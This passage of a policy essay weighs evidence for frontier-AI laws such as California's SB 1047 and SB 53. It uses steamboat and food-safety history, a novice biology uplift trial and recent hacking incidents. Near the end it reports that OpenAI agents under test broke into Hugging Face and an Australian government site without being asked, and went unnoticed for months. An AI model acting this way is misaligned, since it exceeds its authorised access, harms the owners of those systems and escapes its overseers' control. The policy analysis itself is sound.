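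They list fifteen such rules, including registration of frontier systems, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had at least partly adopted all but one, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. The one rule missing from all seven jurisdictions they compared would let courts measure a developer's safety documents against those of its rivals. SB 1047 would have introduced it in California.

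Their distinction also shows that the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, which says that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. But a reporting duty is hardly a highly committal policy, and Bommasani later helped write the report for Governor Newsom that recommended making companies disclose what they know. Casper and colleagues' fairer complaint is that the article's four milestones, such as a classification of risks and a plan for responding to different conditions, are so vague that nobody could say when researchers had reached them, so a legislature could wait for them indefinitely.

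They also point out that five of the article's seventeen authors had company ties it did not list, although its publisher later added a general notice that some affiliations were missing. The unlisted ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

The same caution applies to their comparison with tobacco. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and they compare his words to the strikingly similar ones of recent opponents of SB 1047. But by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the tobacco industry was trying to discredit it. There was no comparable evidence about AI catastrophes for opponents of SB 1047 to discredit. The comparison shows that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that Newsom was doing so when he asked for an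 empirical analysis in his veto message.

The worked example can put a rough value on better information. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is either 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000, with equal odds, and a strict law would cost $1 billion a year and halve the danger. The law would save $2.5 billion a year if the high figure is right, a net gain of $1.5 billion, and $50 million if the low figure is right, a net loss of $950 million. A legislature that doesn't know which figure is right gains $275 million a year on average by passing the law. If it could learn the true figure first, it would pass the law only if the figure was high, and would gain $750 million a year on average. The information is therefore worth $475 million a year, so a reporting law that provided it for $100 million would be a good investment.

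That calculation depends on the reports settling the question. Real reports will rarely do that, especially under a law like SB 53 that excludes most near misses. Casper and his colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI, but they give no figures for either, and the comparison again depends on the risks being fairly likely. They note more convincingly that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require.

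The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts advised on, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The risk of acting too early is smaller when a rule is easy to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, asks for reporting by frontier developers to help research. The request suggests that voluntary publication has not given researchers enough data, although researchers naturally want more and the companies would bear the cost.

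### Boilers, meat and motor cars

American steamboats are an example of the harm that can come from waiting for disasters before legislating. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections, but the law did not define a safe boiler, and it required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats without specifying a number. District judges appointed the inspectors. Many people who understood steamboats were ineligible because they had a financial interest in building them, so some inspectors had doubtful qualifications and standards varied from place to place.

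In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson while racing a competitor. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Congress enacted a new law 33 days later, in about half the time Britain took to pass the Dangerous Dogs Act. By the first of the five marks this was extremely hasty, yet the new Act was much better than the old one. It required pressure tests for boilers, listed the permitted materials, fixed the number of lifeboats and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. Congress had fourteen years of experience with a bad law, which helps explain how it could act so fast and do reasonably well.

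Enforcement remained local, however. In April 1865 a badly repaired boiler exploded on the *Sultana* near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people aboard. Congress did not create a national inspection service, with uniform standards and the power to limit passenger numbers, until 1871. That system lasted, and the Coast Guard later took over its work.

Part of this history supports Dickinson. Congress wrote its worst steamboat law when it knew least, and its later laws drew on facts it could learn only from experience. But the general law of negligence protected passengers throughout those 33 years, and it did not stop captains from racing. Thousands of people died before Congress had the knowledge it used to write the 1871 Act. Steamboats also failed one at a time, so the country could learn from each wreck. Someone who fears a single catastrophe on the scale of a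 pandemic can reasonably object that lawmakers might not get a second attempt.

The food laws of 1906 followed a scandal rather than an accident. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants that horrified the public, and Congress passed two laws. One of them, the Meat Inspection Act, placed federal inspectors inside the plants. Large packers opposed this at first, but once customers stopped trusting their products, they supported it on the condition that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. The law still did what the public wanted, although small competitors found it harder to comply than the large packers did.

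The Pure Food and Drug Act was weaker. It required accurate labels, but the Supreme Court held that it did not forbid false claims that a medicine worked. Makers did not have to show that a product was safe before selling it, as makers of new drugs must today. Instead, regulators had to find dangerous goods on the market and then prove their case. Toxic cosmetics stayed outside the law for decades. A public outcry produced one law with strong powers and one with serious gaps in the same year, so the outcry alone cannot explain the quality of either.

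Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 shows the risk of legislating too early. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, frightened horses and had already caused fatal accidents. Railway companies and the carriage trade also wanted to restrain their new rival. By the 1890s the same rules applied to cars weighing about a ton, but Parliament didn't drop the flag and raise the limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896. Some writers blame the Act for Britain's slow start in making cars, though other countries may have had other advantages.

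The fault in the Locomotive Act was that Parliament wrote the rules for one kind of machine and kept them when others appeared. California's legislators made a similar choice in SB 53 when they set a threshold of 10^26 operations and kept the power to change it for themselves. But an outdated threshold does less harm, because a company wrongly covered by it has to publish documents, while the requirement that someone walk ahead with a flag made the car useless.

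### What researchers have measured since

Biological weapons were among the main dangers that legislators cited, and the committee that examined SB 53 described students who had used chatbots to identify possible pandemic pathogens. Researchers have now tested part of the separate question of whether an untrained person could then make a virus.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques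 or told them which materials to use. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and they got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

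The result should only modestly lower estimates of how much those models helped beginners. So few people finished that the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models and their users improve and specialised tools now make fewer errors with genetic sequences. The trial did not test people with scientific training, who may be better at recognising wrong answers and asking useful questions.

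Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. They overestimated both groups and predicted a large benefit from AI that did not appear. Much of the evidence for SB 1047 was expert opinion about what models would soon enable people to do, and in this trial such opinion was far off.

The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic that Newsom's experts cited in 2025 had suggested the opposite, but they are compatible with the trial. Testing how well a model answers virology questions measures knowledge, while Hong and his colleagues measured how well people carried out hands-on tasks. The second measurement is closer to the harm that concerns legislators, but it took months, and the models it covered were out of date by the time the results appeared. If legislators waited for such a trial of each new model, their rules would always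 be at least one generation behind.

The evidence on hacking has moved in the opposite direction, from Google's early warning about one of its models in 2025 to the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. The break-ins are better evidence than any test, because they happened outside the laboratory and nobody had asked the agents to carry them out. As far as is publicly known, the damage was far below the $500 million threshold in SB 1047. Still, the break-ins could fairly be described as machines running amok, an idea that critics of SB 1047 had dismissed as fiction two years earlier.

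### Well-founded fears and badly made laws

The break-ins are much stronger evidence that the fear was justified than that the laws would have worked. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would have applied too late. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but that is of little use if a company has not noticed what its agent is doing. OpenAI took about two months to discover the entry into the Australian government website.

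SB 53 does worse on this point. Its narrow reporting rules probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because nobody is known to have been hurt, even though the attack was the clearest example so far of what the legislators had feared. SB 1047 would have come closer to requiring a report, because it included a duty to report a model that acts without a user's request.

The same reasoning applies to a law meant to prevent a harm that never occurs. If AI never gives a novice useful help with a virus, that would not show that California was foolish to ask developers what their tests had found. Fire insurance on a house that never burns down is a waste of money only if the premium was far too high given what the owner could have known about the risk, or if the policy excluded the most likely kind of fire. A legislature should likewise be judged by the evidence it had or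 could have obtained when it voted.

The effect of a law passed before any harm has occurred is also hard to measure. Steamboats had exploded often enough before 1871 for people to see whether the new inspectors made a difference. Officials who enforce the frontier-model laws have no earlier AI catastrophes to compare with, so ten years without one could mean that the law worked or that the danger never existed. The reports that developers file could help distinguish these explanations, but only if they include failed attempts to cause harm and near misses.
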